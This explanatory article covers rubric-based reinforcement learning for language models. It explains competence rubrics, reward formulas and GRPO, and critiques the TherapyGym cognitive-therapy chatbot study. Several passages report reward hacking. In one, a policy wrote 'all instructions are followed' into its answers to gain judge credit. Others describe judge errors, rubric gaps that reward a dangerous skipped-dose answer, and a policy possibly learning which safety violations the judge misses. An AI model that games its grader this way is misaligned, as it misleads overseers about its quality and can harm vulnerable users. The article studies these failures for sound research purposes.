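# When professional competence rubrics become reward signals for language models

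## What a competence rubric measures and how its score becomes a reward

A competence rubric is a scoring instrument for judging how well a person does a job. It lists the things a rater has to score, called items, and describes what weak and strong performance look like on each. Clinical supervisors rate recorded therapy sessions with such instruments, medical schools run practical examinations with them, and teachers grade essays with them. Since about 2025, developers of large language models have given rubrics another job. One language model, the judge, scores the output of another, the policy, against the rubric. A formula turns the scores into a single number, the reward, and training then makes high-reward output more likely. Researchers call this rubric-based reinforcement learning. (Many papers call the judge a verifier or an autorater.)

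A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code, but it cannot check whether a therapist listened well. Professions have spent decades writing down what good practice looks like, so their rubrics seem to offer a ready-made target for such skills. But the rubrics' writers had human practitioners in mind, and much of what makes the scores trustworthy is not in the rubrics themselves.

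### Why professions rate people with rubrics

Unaided judgement varies from rater to rater. A medical school needs many examiners to test a whole year group, and whether a student passes should not depend on which examiner they get. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a series of short stations and perform a task at each. According to *Station 2*, an introduction to the format from MSCAA, the assessment alliance of UK medical schools, all students get the same assessment, time and structured mark sheet, which helps to reduce examiner bias and keep the exam reliable. Therapy researchers score sessions for fidelity because a trial proves little about a treatment if the therapists delivered something else. Fidelity means how far a therapist delivers the intended treatment (adherence) and how skilfully (competence).

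Items come in several kinds, and a language model can satisfy some kinds much more cheaply than others.

The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) measures a therapist's skill in cognitive therapy, a talking treatment in which therapist and patient examine the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote its rating manual in 1980. The scale has eleven items, each scored from 0 to 6. On the "Agenda" item, a therapist who set no agenda gets 0, and one who set a vague or incomplete agenda gets 2. A 4 requires an agenda that satisfies both therapist and patient and includes specific target problems, such as anxiety at work. A 6 also requires that the agenda suit the available time and that the therapist set priorities and then follow the agenda. Odd numbers cover the cases in between.

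A behaviour count requires less judgement. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for a change such as drinking less. Coders using the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) count particular things the counsellor does, without judging how well each one was done. "You are worried about your drinking" gets one code. If the counsellor adds "has this been a problem before?", the coder splits the speech into two utterances and gives each its own code. The manual also has four global scores, including Empathy, for which the coder rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

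The University of Edinburgh's *OSCE Station Instructions* (2024) gives an example of a yes-or-no checklist item. In a station where a student assesses how an elderly man walks, the first line of the mark sheet is "Introduces self to patient", and the examiner circles 0 or 2. Researchers usually call a yes-or-no check on a single answer a criterion.

An essay trait looks more like the therapy scale. An invented example is "Organization, 1 to 6", where 1 means the ideas come in no visible order, 4 means the order is clear but has some abrupt jumps, and 6 means each paragraph builds on the one before it.

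All of these are analytic rubrics, in which the rater scores each item separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use the term in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring with language models. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall score. Separate scores let a researcher see which items raters cannot agree on and give a policy's developers some idea of what it is doing badly.

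### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated ratings, or different raters, agree. If two supervisors hear the same recording and one gives its agenda a 2 while the other gives it a 5, that item is unreliable. Raw agreement tends to overstate reliability, because raters who tick most boxes will often agree by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models judge the same research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.53.

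Agreement among human raters on the CTRS is not a very high bar. The original study found a reliability coefficient of 0.59, which *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes as acceptable and in line with other psychotherapy scales. Young and Beck discuss the reasons in their manual. The most serious problem they had seen was a halo effect, where a rater who thinks a therapist is good rates that therapist high on everything. They also list "Understanding" among the hardest items to agree on.

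Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the quality it is named for. For a scale of therapist competence, such evidence could include patients recovering better with higher-scoring therapists. Raters can agree perfectly on a score with poor validity, such as an essay's word count used as a measure of its quality.

Validity fails in two main ways. Construct underrepresentation means the rubric leaves out part of the quality it should measure, as when a checklist credits a student for asking about suicidal thoughts but has no entry for listening to the answer. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores change for reasons unrelated to the quality, as when an essay gains marks for being long.

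Examiners know about the gaps in their forms and compensate for them. The Edinburgh guidance recommends bonus marks to separate the polished student from the one who carried out every item "in a stilted manner". In the walking test, these make up 10 of the 40 marks and reward qualities such as rapport and attention to the patient's concerns. The simulated patient awards another 4. The examiner then records a judgement of the whole performance, regardless of the total. The form is therefore always used within an examination where several people can notice that something is wrong.

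Validation supports a particular use of a rubric's scores in a particular population, not the rubric itself. Moyers and colleagues recommend coding a random 20-minute segment, urge caution in interpreting global scores from shorter or longer ones, and warn that the instrument may not suit sessions without a specific change goal. Those limits apply to human counsellors with human clients. The validation evidence does not cover sessions in which one language model counsels another and a third rates them. Scores from such sessions might still be meaningful, but that would need separate evidence.

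### From item scores to one number

The training loop is easiest to follow with a small invented case. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has three criteria:

- The answer warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin (weight 5).
- It tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller (weight 3).
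- It names signs of bleeding to watch for (weight 2).

The policy first writes several answers to the same question, which differ because its word choices are partly random. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per question in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In therapy, each sample is a whole conversation. Huang and colleagues have another language model play a patient, and the policy conducts several complete sessions with that same patient.

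The judge then reads each output alongside the rubric and scores every item. In the medical experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives all the criteria at once and returns a true-or-false verdict and a short explanation for each. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a separate call for each criterion, so that a favorable verdict on one does not influence the next, as happens with the halo effect in human raters.

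Next comes the formula that combines the scores. In its most common form the reward for an output $y$ to a task $x$ is a weighted average:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2+\dots+w_K s_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $s_k$ is the judge's score on item $k$, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from rubrics of different lengths comparable. An answer to the warfarin question that meets the first two criteria and misses the third gets $(5+3)/10 = 0.8$.

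Someone has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. There are other ways to compute the reward, though most take the weighted sum as their reference point. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights for undesirable features and gives credit for avoiding them, while Huang and colleagues subtract penalties for unsafe behaviour from the therapy scores. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, gives a reward of 1 if the output meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their tests, but it hides how the judge weighs one criterion against another. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning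 for Language Models*, list more variants, including systems that rewrite the rubric while the policy learns.

### How GRPO uses the reward

A reward of 0.8 means little by itself, since a question might be easy or its rubric generous. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by comparing each output only with the others for the same task. It computes an advantage for each output $i$ in a group:

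$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

This is how far an output's reward is from the group average, measured in the group's standard deviations. Suppose the policy wrote four answers to the warfarin question, and their rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 1.0 | +1.07 |
| B | Bleeding warning, referral | 0.8 | +0.50 |
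| C | Bleeding warning only | 0.5 | −0.36 |
| D | Signs of bleeding only | 0.2 | −1.21 |

(The standard deviation here divides by the group size minus one. Dividing by the group size gives 0.30 and slightly larger advantages.)

The update raises the probability of the words in A and B and lowers the probability of those in C and D. Two brakes limit how far it goes. GRPO stops rewarding a change in a word's probability once the change in one round passes a set limit. It also charges the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Shan and Shao write the overall aim as

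$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different their outputs have become, and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Answer C correctly gave the user the most important fact, but training still makes it less likely because the other answers in its group covered more. In the basic version of GRPO, every word in an output gets the same advantage. A therapy session that opened with a good agenda and ended with bad advice gets one number for the whole session, so the policy learns without the item-by-item detail that makes a rubric attractive.

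*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when the outputs in a group have nearly the same score. Suppose four answers under a much longer rubric earn rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.5, more than answer A got for meeting every criterion. If the extra 0.02 came from a judging error, training strongly reinforces whatever caused the error.

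GRPO itself can also lengthen a model's answers during training, so the rubric is not the only possible cause of wordiness. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, describes Dr. GRPO, an earlier correction to the method that targets a bias toward longer responses.

### Rating people, comparing models, training a model

People often confuse three uses of a rubric. One is to rate people. Moyers and colleagues intend their manual for checking treatment in clinical trials, for giving practitioners feedback, and as one component in decisions about training and hiring. A counsellor may well practise the behaviours on the form before a review. But the counsellor also has a client in the room and other reasons to do the job properly, and can't rehearse the same session thousands of times with a score after each attempt.

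Rubrics are also used to compare finished models. HealthBench, for example, tests models on 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A flaw in one of its rubrics may rank the wrong model first, but the test does not change the models.

Training is different because the score changes the model it measures. One pass through the 20,000 medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues, at 16 answers each, produces 320,000 graded attempts. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. This requires no intent to cheat, because a high-scoring phrase need only appear once by chance for the update to make it more likely. Developers usually check the judge's accuracy on the untrained model's answers, but that figure may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later, when thousands of earlier verdicts have shaped the policy's answers.

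The same paper uses rubrics both to train models and to test them, which makes its results harder to interpret. Training against rubrics produced a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training against a judge's plain overall rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the final test, so some of that gain could come from learning what this particular grader scores highly. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but much harder to explain that way, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. That gain suggests that rubric rewards can lead to real learning.

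### What happens when optimization goes too far

The worry about training on an imperfect score is much older than rubric rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Researchers who train language models have often encountered this problem with reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimized a policy against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

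The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of drift above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Beyond that point, further training on the proxy makes the policy worse by the standard that was supposed to matter. Larger proxies gave better results. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not: in their set-up it worked like stopping early, though they cautioned that this finding may depend on the training settings.

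Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score that equals true quality plus random noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then improves true quality, but by less than the score suggests. The fraction of the apparent improvement that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance, which is also the textbook definition of reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.59 and no other fault would deliver about 0.59 points of real improvement for each apparent point. Noise of this kind makes training inefficient, but it cannot make the true score fall. Since the gold score did fall, they concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something else was wrong with the proxy. For rubrics, this means that good agreement between raters does not prevent such a fall if what they agree on can diverge from quality.

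The experiment is a limited guide to competence rubrics because its gold standard was itself a model and its proxies learned from preferences instead of applying written rubric items. Theorists are still working out how the effect scales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* criticizes much earlier work for taking the proxy as given, without considering how the data used to train it limit how far a policy can safely move.

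### Judge error and rubric gaps

With a written rubric, we can say more precisely where the score differs from the quality. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of this difference, which they call verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. Plainer names for them are judge error and rubric gap.

Judge error occurs when the judge credits an item that a better rater would reject under the same rubric. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question reads, "Combining painkillers with blood thinners is a serious matter that deserves care." It never mentions bleeding, but a lenient judge decides the warning is implied and awards the 5 points.

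A rubric gap occurs when a rubric omits something that matters, so a worse performance can score higher even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. Suppose another answer gives the bleeding warning, the referral and the signs to watch for, but adds that the user can skip tomorrow's warfarin to make room for the ibuprofen. It meets all three criteria and gets a reward of 1.0. An answer like B, which is safe but doesn't list the signs of bleeding, gets 0.8. No criterion covers skipped doses, so training favours the answer that could cause a stroke.

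Either way, the result can be rubric gaming, where the rubric score rises without a matching rise in the intended quality. During early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the policy began to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its own answers, and the judge gave it credit for them. The developers fine-tuned a better judge and added two criteria for detecting such tricks. They report that these changes solved the problem in their experiments.

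The two problems need different remedies. A better judge would not give the vague warning about painkillers credit, but it would still give the skipped-dose answer full marks, because that is the correct score under the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found both problems in the same training runs, and replacing a weak judge with a strong one reduced the first much more than the second.

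## Cognitive therapy: training a chatbot on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

Huang and colleagues trained a small chatbot on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), and clinicians' average rating of it rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1. Judge error seems to explain little of this rise, because clinicians and other language models also preferred the trained chatbot. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot became a better therapist, because the reward left out two items central to cognitive therapy, no real patients took part, and even for human therapists the score only weakly predicts whether patients recover.

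### The scale and its raters

Four of the eleven items are about running a session: setting an agenda, asking the patient for feedback, pacing and assigning homework. Three are about the relationship: understanding, collaboration and interpersonal effectiveness (warmth, confidence and professionalism). The other four are closer to the treatment itself. For three of these, the rater looks for a focus on the patient's key thoughts and behaviours, a sensible strategy for change, and skilled use of cognitive-behavioural techniques. The fourth is guided discovery, where the therapist asks questions that help patients draw their own conclusions instead of telling them what to think.

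Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Competence*, found three similar groupings in how one therapist's ratings vary between sessions, though three items did not fit neatly into a single group. When they compared therapists, one factor was enough, because therapists who scored well on some items tended to score well on all of them. That could mean good therapists are good at everything, but a halo effect among raters would produce the same pattern.

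The maximum total is 66, and clinical trials usually treat 40, an average of about 3.6 per item, as the threshold for competence. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes a training programme that required clinicians to score at least 40 on a recorded session with a real client. On 15 sessions that all the programme's raters scored, their reliability was 0.61, close to the 0.59 that Vallis and colleagues found in 1986, and they agreed on who had passed in 93% of the sessions. The scale therefore works better for pass-or-fail decisions than for measuring small differences in score. Reliability was similar in a more recent study that used a German version of the scale, *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, where it ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 depending on the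 session.

### Do patients of higher-scoring therapists recover better?

Researchers have had trouble showing that therapists with higher competence ratings get better results. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled the available studies of several kinds of psychotherapy. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant. They urged caution in interpreting these averages because results differed a lot between studies.

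*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome, so competence accounts for about 3% of the variation in how patients fare. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons that have little to do with technique, and most of these studies did not allow for this. In the seven that did, the correlation was 0.03. But those seven had a total of 517 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true figure could still be 0.17.

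The evidence linking therapists' competence to patients' outcomes is better for cognitive therapy than for most treatments. Power and colleagues found their strongest association there. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis of seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the broader family of treatments, which found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. *Therapist competence ratings in relation to clinical outcome in cognitive therapy* (Shaw, Elkin and colleagues, 1999) found some link in a large American depression trial, though it was weaker and less consistent than expected. The ability to structure the treatment was the part of competence most closely related to recovery. More recently, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall and colleagues, 2024) found that therapists in ordinary clinics delivered CBT competently, but found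 no evidence that their competence was related to patients' outcomes.

One possible explanation is unreliable rating, which Muse and McManus (2013) discuss in a review of how trainers assess CBT competence. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. The usual correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.59, this raises the correlation only from 0.17 to 0.22, so unreliability at that level can't fully explain why the correlation is low.

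Another explanation is that most of the therapists in these studies are fairly good. Trials select, train and supervise them, which leaves little variation in competence to correlate with outcomes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome across the whole range, although the most competent 10% of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. The difference at the extremes is relevant to a chatbot whose scores start near zero.

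### How TherapyGym works

Huang and colleagues call their training environment TherapyGym. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model instructed only to act as a professional CBT therapist online and to be "colloquial and concise". Another small model, Gemma3-4B, played the patient, using a profile of the patient's history, beliefs about themselves, typical thoughts and coping habits. The team instructed it to hesitate, resist change at first and reveal deeper concerns only gradually. They started with 106 profiles and used a data-generation program to expand them to 13,093.

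Each session had ten turns, five for the therapist and five for the patient, which the paper equates with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Over 280 updates, the policy conducted 17,920 sessions, four with each sampled patient. The run took less than four and a half hours and would cost about $700 at public prices, mostly in fees for the judge.

The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It read a whole session and returned all eleven ratings and four yes-or-no safety flags. One flag was for giving medical advice, and the other three were for failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble functioning in daily life.

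To check the judge, two clinicians with CBT training rated 116 sessions in which seven language models played the therapist. Both were members of the research team but did not know which model they were rating. The judge's rank correlation with the clinicians averaged 0.56 across the nine items used in the reward, while the clinicians' correlation with each other averaged 0.58 across all eleven items. The judge could therefore stand in for one clinician about as well as another clinician could, but not on every item. Its correlation on the Agenda item was only 0.30, although that item's level definitions look unusually concrete.

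The remaining two items, Guided Discovery and Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques, were left out because the clinicians did not agree well enough on them. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, were 0.23 and 0.35, against a cut-off of 0.35. Interpersonal Effectiveness scored 0.37 and stayed in. These figures come from only 23 sessions that both clinicians rated, and the 95% interval for Guided Discovery is 0.23 plus or minus 0.45. Keeping noisy items out of a reward makes sense, but 23 sessions are too few to show that these were the noisiest items.

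### What a missed crisis costs

The reward for a session $d$ is

$$R(d)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{c_i(d)}{6}-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\lambda_j\,v_j(d)$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's rating on item $i$, from 0 to 6, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge raises safety flag $j$ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set every skill weight $w_i$ to 1 and every penalty $\lambda_j$ to 0.1.

One rating point on one item adds 1/6, or about 0.167, to the reward. A missed crisis subtracts 0.1, the equivalent of 0.6 of a rating point. A session that ignored a suicidal patient would therefore score higher than an otherwise identical session that addressed the risk but received one point less for pacing. Even a session with all four violations would lose the equivalent of 2.4 out of 54 possible rating points.

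The code may have computed the reward differently, however. The caption to the training curve calls the reward a weighted average, although the appendix on choosing the weights gives each skill a weight of 1, which fits the sum. If the code averaged the nine skills before subtracting the penalties, a rating point adds only 1/54 to the reward, and the penalty for a missed crisis equals 5.4 rating points.

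The paper's account of tuning suggests that the reward averaged the nine skill scores, although the published formula sums them. The paper reports that two other penalties, 0.2 and 1.0, often made the reward negative early in training. The judge gave the untrained model an average skill score of 0.16 and found about 1.5 violations per session. With a penalty of 0.2, the summed version gives a typical reward of $9\times0.16-1.5\times0.2=1.14$, well above zero, while the averaged version gives $0.16-0.30=-0.14$. So each violation cancels 0.6 points under the published formula, but probably canceled closer to 5.4 in training.

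The judge's false alarms make the real incentive weaker than either figure. The judge flagged 21 of the 26 benchmark sessions where clinicians saw a failure to deal with a risk of harm, but also 31 of the other 71. Mishandling a crisis raised the chance of a penalty from 44% to 81%, so on average it added just over a third of the nominal penalty, or about 0.2 points under the published formula and 2 if the skills were averaged. Huang and colleagues wanted a judge that rarely misses a violation and accepted false alarms in return. That is sensible for a screening tool, because a person can look at the flagged sessions and dismiss the mistakes. When the judge's output is used as a reward, nobody corrects these mistakes, so a policy that handles a crisis well often receives the same penalty as one that ignores it.

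### What changed after training

The two clinicians rated 20 sessions by the untrained model and 20 by the trained one, without knowing which was which. The patients came from profiles that the team had kept out of training. The judge rated the same sessions.

| Item | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
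| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focus on key thoughts | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.59** |

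The clinicians' average rating rose from about 0.9 out of 6 for the untrained model to about 3.4 for the trained one, just below the usual threshold of 3.6. The untrained model mostly offered sympathy and reassurance. The trained one asked about specific thoughts, kept returning to a theme and sometimes suggested something to try before the next session.

Safety improved less, with the average violation rate clinicians found across the four categories falling from 0.38 to 0.20. They still found a failure to address a crisis in about a fifth of sessions, down from half, and the rate for abuse did not change. The judge's average also started at 0.38 but fell further, to 0.13. This is what one would expect if the policy had begun to learn which violations the judge misses, but with 20 sessions, the gap could easily be chance.

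When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty and trained on skill alone, the violation rate measured by the judge was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the untrained model. They suggest that the policy had learned to "game" the skill reward at the expense of safety. A more modest reading is that training on skill mostly left safety unchanged, because none of the rubric's nine items directly rewards a therapist for noticing that a patient is in danger. The version trained with the penalty also scored higher on skill, 0.59 against 0.53, so there was no sign that improving safety reduced skill.

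The team also compared GRPO with three other ways to improve the same model. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to predict the replies of human CBT therapists in a collection of counselling transcripts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the same judge and almost the same number of judged sessions as GRPO. But the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring session, and did not keep producing new sessions as it improved. GEPA, a method for prompt optimization, left the model alone and used the judge's feedback to rewrite its instructions. The judge gave these averages:

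| Method | Nine rewarded items | All eleven items |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Prompt optimization (GEPA) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.61 |

GRPO did best overall, but better instructions alone produced 73% of its improvement on the nine rewarded items and scored higher on homework (0.34 to 0.17). A model told only that it is a CBT therapist and should be concise is unlikely to set an agenda in a ten-turn chat. Much of the low starting score therefore reflects missing instructions rather than a lack of ability.

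Oddly, supervised training to imitate human therapists made the model worse than no training at all, and its score for interpersonal effectiveness fell from 0.61 to 0.32. Perhaps a small model copies isolated replies without learning when to use them. Or perhaps what human therapists say over a full session earns few marks when the judge sees only five replies. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would mean the reward is flawed.

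### Did the policy just learn to please one judge?

Judge error probably doesn't explain the gains, at least on the nine rewarded items. The best evidence is the clinicians' ratings in the first table. Judge error should make the judge's scores rise faster than the clinicians' ratings, but the two rose by almost the same amount. After training, the judge gave higher scores than the clinicians for collaboration and lower scores for homework.

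Huang and colleagues then had three judges score 30 sessions from each model. The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with the original judge, from 0.44 to 0.76 with OpenAI's o3-mini and from 0.31 to 0.79 with DeepSeek-R1. Scores vary a lot between judges, so a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it, but all three gave the trained model clearly higher scores.

A clinician from outside the project rated ten sessions of each kind, with averages of 0.19 and 0.69. The reported standard deviation among the ten untrained sessions is strangely small, at 0.012. A single rating point on one item changes a session's average by 0.019, so all ten sessions would have almost identical totals. The figure may be a standard error, which would imply a more normal spread. If not, the clinician was probably rating by overall impression. Blinding doesn't prevent that when one group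 of sessions consists of reassurance and the other is full of CBT exercises.

The policy kept most of its advantage with two patient simulators not used in training, which suggests that it had not just learned the habits of one simulated patient. The average across all eleven items rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with one simulator and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other, with 20 sessions per model and simulator.

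The team also tried to fool the judge by rewriting two or three of the therapist's turns in each of 320 sessions, adding CBT phrases without improving the substance. The average number of such phrases rose from 1.9 to 6.4, while the score fell from 0.232 to 0.228. Padding the same turns without the jargon gave a score of 0.227. This rules out two crude tricks, but the team says subtler ones remain possible, and the policy had thousands of sessions in which it could have learned one.

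The last piece of evidence comes from the two items left out of the reward, guided discovery and technique. With the new patient simulators, the judge's score for guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 in one case and from 0.04 to 0.73 in the other. The score for technique rose from 0.08 to 0.58 and from 0.03 to 0.68. At first sight this is impressive, because training that only taught the policy to score well on the rewarded items would not be expected to improve the others.

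But only the original judge's ratings support these gains. The clinicians' ratings, the outside clinician's ratings and the comparison between judges cover only the nine rewarded items. The judge also rates all eleven items in one response, so a good impression on those nine could easily raise its scores on the other two. Goldberg and colleagues found that human therapists who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. A judge that had learned this pattern would show the same gains whether or not the policy had learned to guide discovery. Clinicians could resolve this by rating the two items in the trained model's sessions, though they would first have to agree on what to look for.

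### Good counselling or good cognitive therapy?

This gap is serious because guided discovery and technique largely distinguish cognitive therapy from kind, well-organized conversation. A sympathetic friend can score well on understanding and warmth. The therapy is supposed to work by helping patients test their beliefs, and a therapist can set an agenda, ask for feedback and assign homework without doing that well.

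The published extracts show the policy doing it both well and badly. It asked a patient whose project had failed to describe one moment when he had thought that everything had to be perfect, and what happened next, which is a real attempt to find the thought behind the feeling. Another patient said that letting her guard down felt like risking everything. The policy told her that she was "catastrophizing—assuming the worst without evidence", but it had not asked whether she had any evidence. The team annotated this as a strength because the therapist had identified an automatic thought. They also credited the line "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support" with setting an agenda, although it names no topic and the patient agreed to nothing. These annotations come from a separate list of simpler indicators and are not CTRS ratings, but they show how easily a checklist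 of CBT behaviours can give credit for a response that has only the form of a technique.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judge on 133 conversations from the AnnoMI collection, all led by human clinicians. The collection's publishers had labelled 110 of them as high quality and 23 as low quality. The judge's scores averaged 0.41 for the high-quality conversations and 0.13 for the low-quality ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the judge rated the high-quality conversation higher about 93% of the time.

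The sessions are motivational interviewing, not cognitive therapy. Because good motivational interviewers listen carefully while bad ones lecture, a judge that could recognize only warmth and attentiveness would pass this test. The good and bad sessions differed most in interpersonal effectiveness, understanding, collaboration and guided discovery, most of which belong to good counselling of any kind. The good sessions averaged the equivalent of 27 points out of 66, far below the threshold for competence, which is reasonable for counsellors who weren't trying to do cognitive therapy. The test shows that the judge can tell good human counselling from bad, but it doesn't show whether the judge can recognize skilled cognitive therapy.

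A better test keeps the therapist the same and changes the treatment. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, using a related instrument, the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis (CTS-Psy). They used language models to rate human therapists and did not train anything on the scores. Their 102 test sessions came from a randomized trial in which one therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive contact. The ratings distinguished the two treatments on core therapeutic skills. The therapist's general ability can't explain this difference, because the same person delivered both treatments.

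The comparison with human experts is less encouraging. The CTS-Psy has 60 yes-or-no items, and two supervisors who rated the same ten sessions had a kappa of 0.71. On 30 sessions with expert ratings, the best model setting reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. In that setting, the model found relevant passages before scoring and handled six items at a time. When it scored first and justified itself afterwards, accuracy was 0.67. Even the best setting gets more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. That may be tolerable when a supervisor reads the feedback, but a policy in training would have many errors to exploit.

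A model may be able to tell CBT from supportive contact without being able to tell skilled CBT from clumsy CBT. Testing whether it can judge skill would require expert-rated CBT sessions of varying quality, conducted by human therapists. Pillai and colleagues have 30 such sessions, but TherapyGym's judge has not been tested on any.

### Ten turns and a simulated patient

A TherapyGym session is also much shorter than the sessions the scale was made for. It lasts ten turns, with no sessions before or after. Training gives the policy no feedback on whether the patient did the homework or felt worse the next day, so the policy can earn marks for an assignment that no one would complete.

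Some of the scale also doesn't apply to text. To score a 6 for Feedback, a therapist must be adept at responding to non-verbal feedback, and the example for a 6 in Understanding is a sympathetic tone of voice. The judge's instructions kept both descriptions.

The simulated patient may be easier to help than a real one. To check the simulator, Huang and colleagues asked a person to match 40 conversations to ten patient profiles, and all 40 matches were correct. The simulator therefore sticks to its profile, but this test doesn't show whether it reacts to good and bad interventions as a depressed person would. Those reactions matter for training because the patient's replies determine which of the policy's moves appear to work.

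Developers are already applying these scales beyond simulations. Pillai and colleagues cite two studies. Rollwage and colleagues (2026) report that enhanced language models can approach or exceed clinicians' competence on the CTRS at the scale of a deployed service, and Bedi and colleagues (2026) compared models with human clinicians in CBT. If chatbots can match clinicians on the scale, its weak link to recovery matters more, because a developer could easily take a passing score as evidence that the treatment works.

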